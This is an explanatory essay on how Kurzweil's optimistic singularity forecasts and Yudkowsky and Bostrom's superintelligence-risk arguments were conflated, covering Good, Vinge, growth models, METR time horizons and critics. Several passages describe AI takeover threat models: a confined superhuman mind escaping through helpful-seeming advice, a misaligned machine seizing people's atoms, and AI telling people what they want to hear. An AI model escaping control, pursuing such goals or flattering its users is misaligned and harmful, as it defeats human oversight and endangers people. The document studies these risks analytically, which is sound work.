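# How Kurzweil's optimistic singularity and warnings about superintelligence came to be treated as one idea

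## The two ideas and the word they shared

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history caused by technology or by the arrival of minds more intelligent than human ones. Two groups of writers have done much to popularize the idea, but they expect very different outcomes. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, predicts that accelerating technology will bring a good future by about 2045, in which people have merged with their machines and live as long as they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who became known for his work at Oxford University, warn that a machine far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity unless its makers get its goals right first.

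Critics and journalists have often written about the two ideas as one belief. To judge whether they were right, it is useful to distinguish singularity optimists from risk advocates. Singularity optimists are writers who, like Kurzweil, expect advanced AI to bring a good future on the present path. Risk advocates are writers and organisations that argue that such AI could cause a catastrophe and that work to prevent one should start early. Many people who think about the subject, including some who started it, fit neither group.

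### Good's machine and its proviso

Both sides trace their thinking to I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the wartime code-breaking centre, and helped to run some of the first electronic computers there. The founding text is his paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the year 2000. He also thought that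 anyone who could build a machine with average human abilities could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money.

Good thought the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People would have to learn the method of control from the machine, since he did not assume they would work it out for themselves.

James Barrat, a documentary film-maker who has written a book about the dangers of AI, observes that people who quote the passage usually leave out the condition. His *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* adds that they also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, where Good claimed that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A reader who sees neither misses both the worry in Good's condition and how much he hoped for in his opening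 sentence.

Good's expectations changed over forty years, though his argument stayed the same. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture he gave at IBM six years before his famous paper, described the explosion and said that it might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race". The outcome would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. In 1965 he wrote that humanity could not survive without the machine. In 1998, in a biographical note for a computing society award, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Barrat found the note among papers that Good's former assistant gave him. He admits that he had always grouped Good with optimists like Kurzweil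 until he read it.

The intelligence explosion is compatible with any outcome. Someone who accepts the idea needs a further premise, about the machine's goals or whether anyone could control it, to conclude that the future will be wonderful or that humanity will not survive. Two people can therefore accept Good's argument and still disagree about most of what it would mean for the public.

The fear appeared early, rather than as a later reaction to the hope. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about danger from AI, has an entry on Turing for 1951, eight years before Good's lecture at IBM. Turing expected thinking machines to surpass human powers before long and, at some stage, to take control.

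### Vinge's word and Kurzweil's dates

Good never used the word "singularity". Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, did the most to attach it to Good's idea. He had used the word in a magazine article in 1983 and in a novel in 1986, but his essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium spread it much more widely. In that essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from a computer, from a large network that "woke up" together with its users, from an intimate link between people and computers, or from biological improvements to the human brain.

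Vinge credited the word to the mathematician John von Neumann. In a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam later wrote down, von Neumann had spoken of technology accelerating towards some "essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress that kept getting faster. Vinge himself thought the superhuman mind was essential, and that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. So by 1993 the word already had two meanings, and the essay that made it popular contained both.

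The essay also mixes optimism with fear. Vinge mentioned his own "rampant technological optimism", then asked how bad the period after the singularity could be and answered that it could be pretty bad. He listed human extinction as one possibility, and said it might not be the most frightening. He doubted that anyone could safely confine a superhuman machine, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually find some helpful-looking advice that set it free. He also thought laws would fail, because a country that banned the technology would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He still believed that people could influence the starting conditions, and suggested that strengthening human intelligence might be easier than building an artificial one. Readers who learned about the singularity from Vinge found hope and dread in the same essay, which makes some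 of the later merging of the two ideas seem less careless.

Kurzweil is an inventor who has worked on reading machines, speech recognition and electronic musical instruments. He says he began studying technological trends because most inventions fail through bad timing. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described human life after human and machine thinking begin to blur. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) then gave "singularity" the meaning that most general readers now know: a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He bases the forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological advances speed up further advances, and that progress follows exponential curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive.

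Kurzweil gives two dates, which people often confuse. The first is 2029, when he expects a computer to pass a valid Turing test, meaning that a judge who converses with a person and a machine cannot tell which is which. He takes passing to mean that the machine has human-level intelligence. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions* quotes him calling 2029 "the consistent date I've predicted". His date for the singularity is 2045. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, explains the gap in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his reasoning. He does not think the events of the early 2030s will expand human intelligence enough to count as the singularity. By his figures, the computing capacity added each year by the mid-2040s will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today, and he does consider that a rupture. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity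 is Nearer*, still put the singularity at around 2045.

Kurzweil is an optimist, but he also sees danger. He describes the coming epoch as "neither utopian nor dystopian", says that it will also amplify people's ability to act on destructive impulses, and gives a long chapter to the promise and peril of new technology. He stops quoting Good's famous passage just before the condition about docility, but it would be unfair to make much of the omission, because directly above it he quotes Vinge on "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He is an optimist because he expects the present path to lead to machines that are human, only no longer biological, which would leave no rival species for people to lose to.

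By 2007 the word had spread widely enough to irritate Yudkowsky. In a post for the blog of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he separated three meanings:

- accelerating change, Kurzweil's sense, on which smooth curves let a forecaster date new inventions;
- the event horizon, Vinge's sense, on which nobody can foresee what comes after smarter-than-human minds, because foreseeing it would take a mind at least that smart;
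- the intelligence explosion, the sense of Good and of Yudkowsky himself, on which minds that improve themselves get very far very fast.

Yudkowsky argued that the modest versions of the three ideas support one another, but the strong versions tend to conflict. He complained about people who mashed all three into "Singularity paste", and even more about people who had read none of the arguments and thought the whole thing was a religion for geeks.

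Yudkowsky himself advocated one of the three positions he was sorting, so he had a stake in the result. Still, Kurzweil's book supports part of his classification. Kurzweil writes that looking beyond the event horizon is difficult but possible, and then does so at length, which nobody who held the strong version of Vinge's view could do. Contributors to the wiki of LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, later adopted the same three meanings and noted that people on the site mostly use "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion.

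The word "singularity" has remained ambiguous since the quarrel ended. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the singularity had arrived, but he described it as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is much closer to Kurzweil's sense of the word than to Vinge's.

### The risk advocates and their terms

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small American non-profit, in 2000. It first aimed to hasten superintelligence and only later worked to prevent a disaster. It was eventually renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but for more than a decade the best-known organisation warning about superintelligence had "Singularity" in its name, the same word Kurzweil used for his optimistic vision.

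Bostrom reached a wider and more academic audience. He had studied physics and computational neuroscience as well as philosophy, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that keeping a superintelligent machine safe is hard enough to deserve serious research now, even if the machine is decades away. *Machine Smart*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, summarized his conclusion as advice that people should be very careful about what kind of intelligent machines they build.

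Three terms recur in this literature. A superintelligence is a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field of thought, so a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. A superintelligence need not be kind, wise or conscious. A misaligned AI system is one that pursues goals its makers or humanity would not endorse. It need not be malicious, and could be misaligned simply because its makers gave a poor description of what they wanted. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's early name for the opposite, an advanced AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. "Friendly" describes the AI's goals, not its manner. The vocabulary spread to Kurzweil, whose 2005 book has a passage on protection from "unfriendly" AI.

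### Three ways of merging them

People can treat the optimists and the risk advocates as one in different ways, only one of which is plainly a mistake.

Misattribution is the mistake of assigning to one side a claim that only the other makes. For example, a reviewer who wrote that Bostrom predicted superintelligence would arrive in 2045 would be wrong, because that date is Kurzweil's. Anyone can check such a claim against Bostrom's published work.

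Grouping by origin means treating the two sides as one movement because they share people, money, meetings or hopes. Suppose a historian writes that Yudkowsky and Kurzweil came out of the same futurist scene and spoke at the same conferences. If they did, the historian is right, even though they disagreed about the future, because members of a movement often disagree. But claiming that they also shared a belief requires evidence beyond their speaking at the same conferences.

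Shared-premise criticism is an objection to something both sides assume. Suppose a neuroscientist says that nobody has shown a mind can keep redesigning itself to become more intelligent, so there is no reason to expect either the paradise or the catastrophe. She may be wrong about minds, but she has not confused the two sides, and she doesn't need to dwell on a difference between them that doesn't affect her objection.

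Real texts are messier than these examples because one paragraph can contain both a fair objection to self-improving machines and a false statement about who predicted what. The false statement does not refute the objection. Until the early 2000s Yudkowsky wanted researchers to build superintelligence as fast as possible, so a critic can accurately report that as his view in 1999 but not in 2015. A critic can also accurately say that Kurzweil discusses dangers, but would misrepresent him by saying he expects them to wipe out humanity.

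Different parts of the question need different evidence. The arguments themselves show whether the two positions really diverge, and so whether there is anything to misattribute. Critics' texts show what kind of merging scientists and philosophers did, and journalism and popular books show what kind most readers saw. Yudkowsky's own record shows whether the merging was once accurate. Organisations' records can date the risk advocates' attempts to separate themselves from the optimists. The reactions of scientists and funders show how the merging harmed each side. Only press counts, surveys and experiments could establish how common the merging was and whether it changed anyone's mind, since even a long collection of quotations couldn't settle either question.

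## What each argument claims and where they part

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both argue that one improvement makes the next easier, but they disagree about where this feedback happens. Kurzweil sees it across all of technology, beginning long before computers, and considers it regular enough to predict dates. Yudkowsky is concerned with a feedback loop that starts only when a machine can do AI research, and he does not claim to know when that will be.

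### From a smooth curve to a good future

Kurzweil (2001) began *The Law of Accelerating Returns* by arguing that most forecasters wrongly expect progress to continue at its recent pace, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He estimated that the pace of technical progress doubles every decade. At that rate, a century of progress, measured at the pace of 2001, would take 25 years, and the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress.

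Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He worked out how much speed $1,000 bought in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and found that the doubling time had shrunk from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by the time he wrote. Moore's Law, the observation that engineers fit twice as many transistors on a chip about every two years, covers only the last part of this history, because earlier machines used relays, vacuum tubes and then single transistors. In Kurzweil's account, each technology follows an S-shaped curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau, and engineers switch to a new technology when the old one nears its limit. He expected Moore's Law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips. Since Kurzweil already accepted that transistors cannot shrink forever,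 a critic has to show that one day no replacement will arrive in time, and several scientists have tried to do so.

Kurzweil also offered a small mathematical model, in which V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = aW, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to power, dW/dt = bV. Then dW/dt = abW, so knowledge and power both grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially and speeds up the learning, the growth rate itself keeps rising, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. The model shows that his idea is coherent, but evidence that it is true has to come from the 49 machines, because the exponential follows directly from the assumption that better computers speed up the design of computers in exact proportion.

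To turn the curve into dates, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity. He put it at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. According to his 2001 curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and enough to match all human brains combined around 2049. Other estimates of the brain's capacity are much higher or lower, but Kurzweil argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move the dates by relatively few years.

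Suppose that computers fall short of some capacity by a factor of 1,000, and that their power doubles every 18 months. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so they reach that capacity in about 15 years. If the target turns out to be ten times higher, they need a little over three more doublings, which adds only about five years. The forecast is more sensitive to the doubling time, since a change from 18 months to 24 also adds five years. The calculation estimates when the hardware will arrive, but it doesn't address what a machine with that hardware would try to do.

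Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He preferred to get the software by copying the brain. Researchers would freeze a brain, slice it thinly and record every connection, and by about 2030 they would send robots the size of blood cells to scan living brains from the inside. He also mentioned training neural networks to read, and expected computers to understand written documents by the second decade of the century and then work through the world's literature. Training on text is much closer than brain scanning to how engineers built today's language models. Kurzweil thought the first human-level machine, however it was built, would "necessarily soar past" people, because machines remember perfectly, run faster than neurons and can copy what they have learned to one another.

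In his 2024 book, Kurzweil expects people to merge with computers next. During the 2030s, they would connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that does most of the abstract thinking, to computers in the cloud. By 2045 this would expand their minds millions of times, an event he now calls the "singularity". He supports the timetable with the price of computing. When he wrote, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, or one doubling roughly every 16 months. This is impressive support for his argument about computing power, but it is not evidence that surgeons can connect a brain to all that power or that people would want them to.

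Kurzweil's good outcome depends on humans merging with machines. He wrote in 2001 that progress would "literally get out of our control" and that people were under an illusion if they thought they could switch it off. Many readers would mistake that for a warning from Yudkowsky, but Kurzweil was not alarmed, because he expected the new intelligence to "continue to represent the human civilization". People who stayed biological would see superhuman minds as "transcendent servants", able to satisfy human wishes with a trivial part of their capacity. He argues for this step much less than for the others. His reason is that the new minds will come from human brains and human technology, so they will be human in the ways that count. If they did not inherit human values, his conclusion would be false even if all his growth curves held.

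### From self-improvement to catastrophe

The risk argument does not use a curve. Yudkowsky gave Horgan a short version of it in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview on Scientific American's blog network. Horgan had once mistaken him for a disciple of Kurzweil.

Yudkowsky starts from Good's self-improving machine and models each improvement as leading to further improvements k times as large. If the first improvement has size 1, the total after n rounds is 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹.

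With k = 0.9, each gain is a tenth smaller than the one before, and the total levels off at 10 however many rounds follow. With k = 1.1, the total passes 1,100 after 50 rounds and keeps climbing. Someone watching might not notice the difference at first, since after ten rounds the totals are only about 6.5 and 16. In 2007 Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission triggers fewer than one other on average and runs away if it triggers more than one.

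The sum gives a speed from one round to the next, but it can't be used to predict a date, because a round might last an hour or several years and nobody knows when the first one will begin. Like Kurzweil's curve, it also leaves out the machine's goals.

Yudkowsky does not claim to know k, but he thinks some facts count against a fizzle. Chess programs did not hit diminishing returns after passing the best human players. Human brains are not exponentially larger than chimpanzee brains. Mutations with very small benefits do not spread through a whole species, so the mutations that made early humans cleverer must have brought substantial benefits. Signals in nerve fibres travel at about a millionth of the speed of light, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to think that the brain's software is closer to perfect than its hardware. These facts make it hard to believe that human intelligence is near a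 ceiling, but they are weaker evidence about k, since a machine could have plenty of room to improve and each step could still be harder than the last. Yudkowsky told Horgan that the debate is not simple and referred him to a longer paper.

The next premise is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky pictures all possible minds as an enormous sphere, with every human who has ever lived inside a tiny dot, because people share basically one brain design. "Artificial intelligence" refers to everything outside the dot. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask what superintelligences want, as if they were a foreign tribe with its own customs, because different designs would have different goals. When Horgan suggested that superintelligent beings would be peaceful because they would realize that violence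 is stupid, Yudkowsky replied that an action can be a stupid way to reach a goal, but an ultimate goal cannot be stupid in the same sense. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips makes no mistake in its reasoning when it turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

Machines with different goals might still behave alike. Matter and energy are useful for nearly everything, including making paperclips and proving theorems, so Yudkowsky tentatively expects many superintelligences to seek them. He expects "partial but not total convergence", because makers who understood the possible designs well enough could build an exception. Without such an exception, people would be in danger because their bodies contain atoms the machine could use, even if it did not hate them. If it were powerful enough to take people apart without their cooperation, it would not need to bargain with them.

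Catastrophe is then the default, because to avoid it the makers have to know how to build an AI that keeps its goals while it rewrites itself, and they have to specify goals that look simple to a human being but aren't. Yudkowsky told Horgan that outcomes "can be made good", but that this would take hard work and the people in a position to do it might have no immediate incentive.

Yudkowsky also listed three ways he could be wrong. There might be no intelligence explosion, the methods engineers develop for controlling weaker systems might work well on much stronger ones, or moral internalism might be true, which he takes to mean that every sufficiently advanced AI would inevitably be nice. In any of these cases, he said, his institute's work was never necessary, and its donors could have bought mosquito nets instead. Kurzweil's optimism depends instead on a possibility Yudkowsky didn't list,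 that the superintelligence will not be separate from people.

None of these steps depends on a date. Yudkowsky says that nobody has a graph of progress towards strongly self-improving AI, so nobody can know whether it is near or far. He concludes that people should consider a wide range of dates and start work early. Disproving Kurzweil's date of 2045 would therefore leave the risk argument intact. Showing that k must stay below 1 would probably weaken Yudkowsky's argument more than Kurzweil's, because the feedback Kurzweil describes also runs through human engineers and growing budgets.

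### Why the strong claims conflict

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave each of his three meanings of "singularity" a core claim and a strong claim. The core claims are only that technology speeds up, that minds smarter than people would make the future very strange, and that such minds could make themselves smarter still. He did not spell out how the core claims support one another, but if technology speeds up, smarter minds should arrive sooner than people expect. Once they exist, they can improve themselves, and the more they succeed, the stranger the future becomes.

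The strong claims contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's Law to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Vinge's strong claim is that people cannot predict what smarter minds will do, which rules this forecast out. Yudkowsky illustrated the point with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. To know where it will move, a person would have to play as well as it does. The strong version of the intelligence explosion rules the forecast out for a different reason. Moore's Law recorded what human engineers achieved at the speed of human neurons, and minds that ran at the speed of transistors would make progress faster than it predicts.

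Yudkowsky's warning also conflicts with Vinge's strong claim that nobody can foresee anything about a superintelligence. The warning depends on at least one prediction, that a superintelligence will have a use for people's atoms, so Yudkowsky has to reject Vinge's claim, as Kurzweil does.

This makes Yudkowsky's complaint about "Singularity paste" more than a quarrel over words. Anyone who holds all three strong claims contradicts themselves, and a critic who imagines an opponent believing in both Kurzweil's dates and Yudkowsky's explosion has given that opponent contradictory beliefs. But the complaint doesn't apply to a writer who attributes only the three core claims to everyone in the discussion, because by Yudkowsky's own account in the essay, those claims belong together.

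### The differences Yudkowsky listed

Horgan asked Yudkowsky how his singularity differed from Kurzweil's, and Yudkowsky answered with eleven points, several of them about method. He said that AI is a software problem, so Moore's Law cannot predict when it will arrive, and that a graph predicting smarter-than-human AI stops being useful once that AI exists. He also doubted that progress had been speeding up. He thought the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010, and he accepted that productivity was stagnating in rich countries. This went further than the 2007 essay, in which he had counted accelerating change as support for his own view.

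Yudkowsky did not expect the first superhuman minds to come from merging people with machines. He compared this to fitting a horse with a robotic exoskeleton, which engineers could barely begin to do a century after the first cars, and which would still leave the horse slower than a car. He also did not expect neuroscience to supply the design, just as birds had not supplied the look of the first aeroplanes. He said it was false to tell people that they were on "a default trajectory to great and wonderful times". He had also stopped using the word "singularity", because people had given it too many incompatible meanings.

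The merger is only one item in Kurzweil's list of eleven, but his case for a good future depends on when it happens. If people merge with machines before any separate machine becomes superintelligent, they will have no rival to lose to. The merger may come too late to protect anyone if the separate machine comes first. Kurzweil's timetable puts human-level AI in 2029 and connections between brains and the cloud only in the 2030s. He also says that an AI able to pass his Turing test will already have abilities "far beyond the best humans in most fields". So by his account, such machines will exist for some years before people merge with them, and during that time his case depends on his argument from descent alone.

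On the questions that a government or a donor would ask, the two positions come out like this:

| | Kurzweil | Yudkowsky, as he told Horgan |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Human-level AI by 2029, singularity around 2045 | None; it could be near or far |
| Route | Cheaper computing, then human-level AI, then a merger of brains and machines | AI software that improves itself |
| Outcome on the present path | Good, with serious dangers on the way | Catastrophic, although a good one is possible |
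| Recommended action | Keep developing AI, make it safe, spread its powers widely and improve human institutions | Start research early on how to give AI the right goals |

### What the two sides share

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky agree on more than the table shows. Both expect superintelligence, and both think it could be wonderful. When Horgan asked Yudkowsky about immortality, he answered seriously that living much longer than a few trillion years would require physicists to be wrong about the fate of the universe. Kurzweil also expects a loop of self-improvement much like Good's. In his 2001 essay he imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's, making themselves still more intelligent until they achieve a century of progress in an hour. Although Kurzweil's scientists are enhanced people and Yudkowsky's are software, doubts about such steep self-improvement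 count against both arguments.

By 2001, Kurzweil was also debating the dangers of technology. The computer scientist Bill Joy had written an essay for Wired, *Why the future doesn't need us*, that called on researchers to give up some dangerous technologies, and the two men often appeared together as optimist and pessimist. Kurzweil rejected Joy's remedy but usually ended up defending his claim that the dangers were technically possible. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away, Kurzweil answered that a hundred years of progress at the current pace would take only 25 years. His belief in accelerating returns made him hopeful about medicine, but it also made him take Joy's fears more seriously than the laureate did.

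In the peril chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil's main remedy is to build defences faster than threats develop, for example by monitoring for dangerous pathogens, along with limited moratoriums on particular technologies. He is vaguer about AI, where he thinks the best protection is a society that values liberty, tolerance and knowledge, because machines that are part of a society will reflect its values. *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* notes that he treats defences against engineered organisms and nanotechnology as very difficult but necessary to avoid a catastrophe, and argues that the same logic should apply to AI that has gone wrong.

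Kurzweil's 2024 book has a chapter called "Peril", and its introduction says that if people mishandle the coming changes, "our very survival is in question". In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, a TIME article adapted from the book, Kurzweil (2024) goes further and often sounds like a risk advocate. He writes that people will not be able to understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions even if it explains them, just as the best human Go player could not fully follow the reasoning of a much stronger program. He warns that military powers will have strong incentives to race for superintelligence and may neglect alignment, the work of making an AI's goals match human ones. He also recommends research into how to make AI systems report everything relevant they know, because they may otherwise tell people what they think people want to hear.

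Kurzweil remains "cautiously optimistic", for two main reasons. The first is that each step towards superintelligence has to find buyers, so companies have an incentive to make AI beneficial. The second is that AI will reflect human values "because in an important sense it will *be* us". The market argument is hard to reconcile with his own warning, since an AI that told people what they wanted to hear would sell very well. The second reason relies again on the merger, which Yudkowsky flatly denies with his picture of the tiny dot inside the sphere. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, the New Republic's review of the 2024 book, describes Kurzweil's career as an attempt to correct the image of AI as an external threat, which most people know from HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Kurzweil's books do address the danger, so critics have a much better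 case when they accuse him of giving poor reasons for his confidence than when they accuse him of ignoring the risk.

### Forecasters who extrapolate after all

The difference in method has narrowed since the interview, in which Yudkowsky said there was no graph of progress towards self-improving AI. Researchers who worry about AI risk have since drawn some. METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, pays skilled professionals to complete a set of mostly software tasks, records how long they take, and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time.

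METR (2026) re-estimated these horizons in January with 228 tasks. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, from 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. The horizon of the best systems had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Kurzweil had also reported a shrinking doubling time for the calculators and computers he studied.

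The recent figures, where the curve is steepest, are also the least reliable. METR's researchers think that part of the speed-up comes from their new mix of tasks, and they had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Their estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from 170 to 729 minutes. According to the update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they corrected an error in their calculations in March 2026. In May, when they added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, they warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with their current tasks.

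They chose an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and they have seen no sign of the slowdown that would suggest an S-curve. They also admit that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, and Kurzweil's critics say he confused the two. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

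Other researchers have built forecasts on METR's curve. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* lists doubling times of about three and a half months in 2025 among the reasons for a changed forecast. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, goes much further and publishes dates. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate programming. They estimated when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning a system so good that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, both about a year and a half earlier than their estimates from three months before.

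In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more trends, the revenue of the leading AI company and how much AI speeds up programmers. The simplest forecast from the second uses Kurzweil's kind of extrapolation and has the same form as the 15-year example above. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already lets programmers work twice as fast, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028.

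He would recognize less of what comes after it. In the group's full model, AI systems that automate research speed up further research, so a smooth curve leads into something like Good's explosion. The model avoids Yudkowsky's objection to extending a graph past the point where machines become smarter than people, because its assumptions about progress change as machines take over the research. It does not address his other objection, that nobody knows where the threshold lies. The group concedes it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. Its forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

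When Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky, it would have been wrong to say that Yudkowsky used exponential curves to predict when AI would arrive. It is fair to say this of risk-minded forecasters in 2026, and objections to extrapolating from curves now apply to people on both sides. Those objections still concern only dates. METR's time horizons and the programmers' speed are measures of ability, and they don't affect the argument about an AI's goals.

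Such forecasts can also be too cautious. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an example from models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that the time horizon for such answers could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and estimated 30 minutes for the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, probably already has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, though the researchers can give only a rough figure because it solves so many of the test tasks. If this estimate is right, the forecast was off by about three years within a few months. Yudkowsky had told Horgan that ignorance calls for a wide range of dates, and forecasters still need a wide range even with better graphs than he had.

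## How scientists and philosophers merged them

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* set off a public argument in 2014, and many of the scientists and philosophers who joined it were responding to people more famous than Bostrom. Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Bill Gates said he was concerned too. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, began his column *Apocalypse A.I* (2017) with these three warnings, and other critics also started from them. These short warnings contained little of Bostrom's reasoning, so critics who had not read him had to guess what it was, and some assumed it was the same as Kurzweil's.

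Individual texts can show that a critic merged the two arguments, and how, but not how common this was, because the critics who wrote most memorably about superintelligence are not a random sample of scientists. A much larger collection has the same limit. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) drew on dozens of articles, papers and interviews and sorted the sceptics' arguments by the kind of mistake they thought each one contained. Their classification shows the range of objections but not how common they were.

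### Brooks, Searle and the question of when

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, told everyone to relax in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), a post for his company's website that Robohub republished. He thought people had mistaken real progress in one part of AI for progress towards a mind with its own intentions. By then, engineers could train a system to pick out videos containing cats, but the system did not know what a cat was, or that a cat has more in common with a dog than with a salamander.

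Brooks did not expect faster chips to close that gap, and he compared the problem to flight. People had been building winged aircraft for more than a century before engineers at MIT got one to land on a branch as birds do. Computers helped, but the engineers succeeded because they had worked out the mathematics of stalling. Brooks expected AI with a will of its own to require much harder discoveries and to take centuries.

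Brooks wrote of prominent people "in tech but not AI" and mentioned in passing that MIRI had researchers who worried about evil AI, but he named neither Kurzweil nor Bostrom. His comparison with flight is a good objection to anyone who predicts the date of human-level AI from hardware trends. Kurzweil is the obvious target, although he too had written that hardware was not sufficient. Yudkowsky would agree with Brooks, since he also treats AI as a software problem whose solution can't be dated using Moore's Law.

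John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, did name Bostrom. A month earlier, he had reviewed *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books and described it as a warning of "the impending apocalypse". In his summary, computers as intelligent as people would arrive soon, and the superintelligent computers that followed would quite probably destroy everyone.

Rob Bensinger answered both men in January 2015, in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. He fully accepted the point about flight, but objected that Bostrom's views had started the recent debate and that "Bostrom isn't a Kurzweilian". As evidence, he cited a 2013 survey that asked the most cited AI researchers when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Their median answers were a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070, assuming scientific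 work continued without serious interruption. Bostrom thought these answers gave too little probability to later dates, and would have put more than a 10% chance on such machines still not existing in 2075, or even in 2100. Kurzweil's date of 2029 falls near the early end of the experts' range, so the experts were more doubtful than Kurzweil, and Bostrom was more doubtful than the experts.

Kurzweil leaves about 15 years between human-level AI and the singularity, whereas Bostrom expects superintelligence to follow human-level AI quickly, because machines will take over the work of improving machines. His prediction is easy to misread as a prediction that superintelligence will come soon, and Searle may have misread it that way.

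Searle's summary wrongly attributes Kurzweil's confidence about dates to Bostrom. Searle could reply that a few decades is soon for an event of this size, but he would have more trouble defending the word "impending". The charge against Brooks is weaker. Bensinger guessed that Brooks had inferred an early date from the urgency of the warnings and connected that early date with Kurzweil, but nothing in Brooks's post confirms this.

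Brooks also argued that if human-level AI is centuries away, people who study its dangers today are probably wasting their time, whatever goals it turns out to have. This argument does apply to Bostrom. Bensinger answered that what matters is how long AI will take to build compared with how long it will take to make safe. If AI were 200 years away but safe AI were 250 years away, the long wait would be little comfort, and security research usually does trail behind the inventions that need it.

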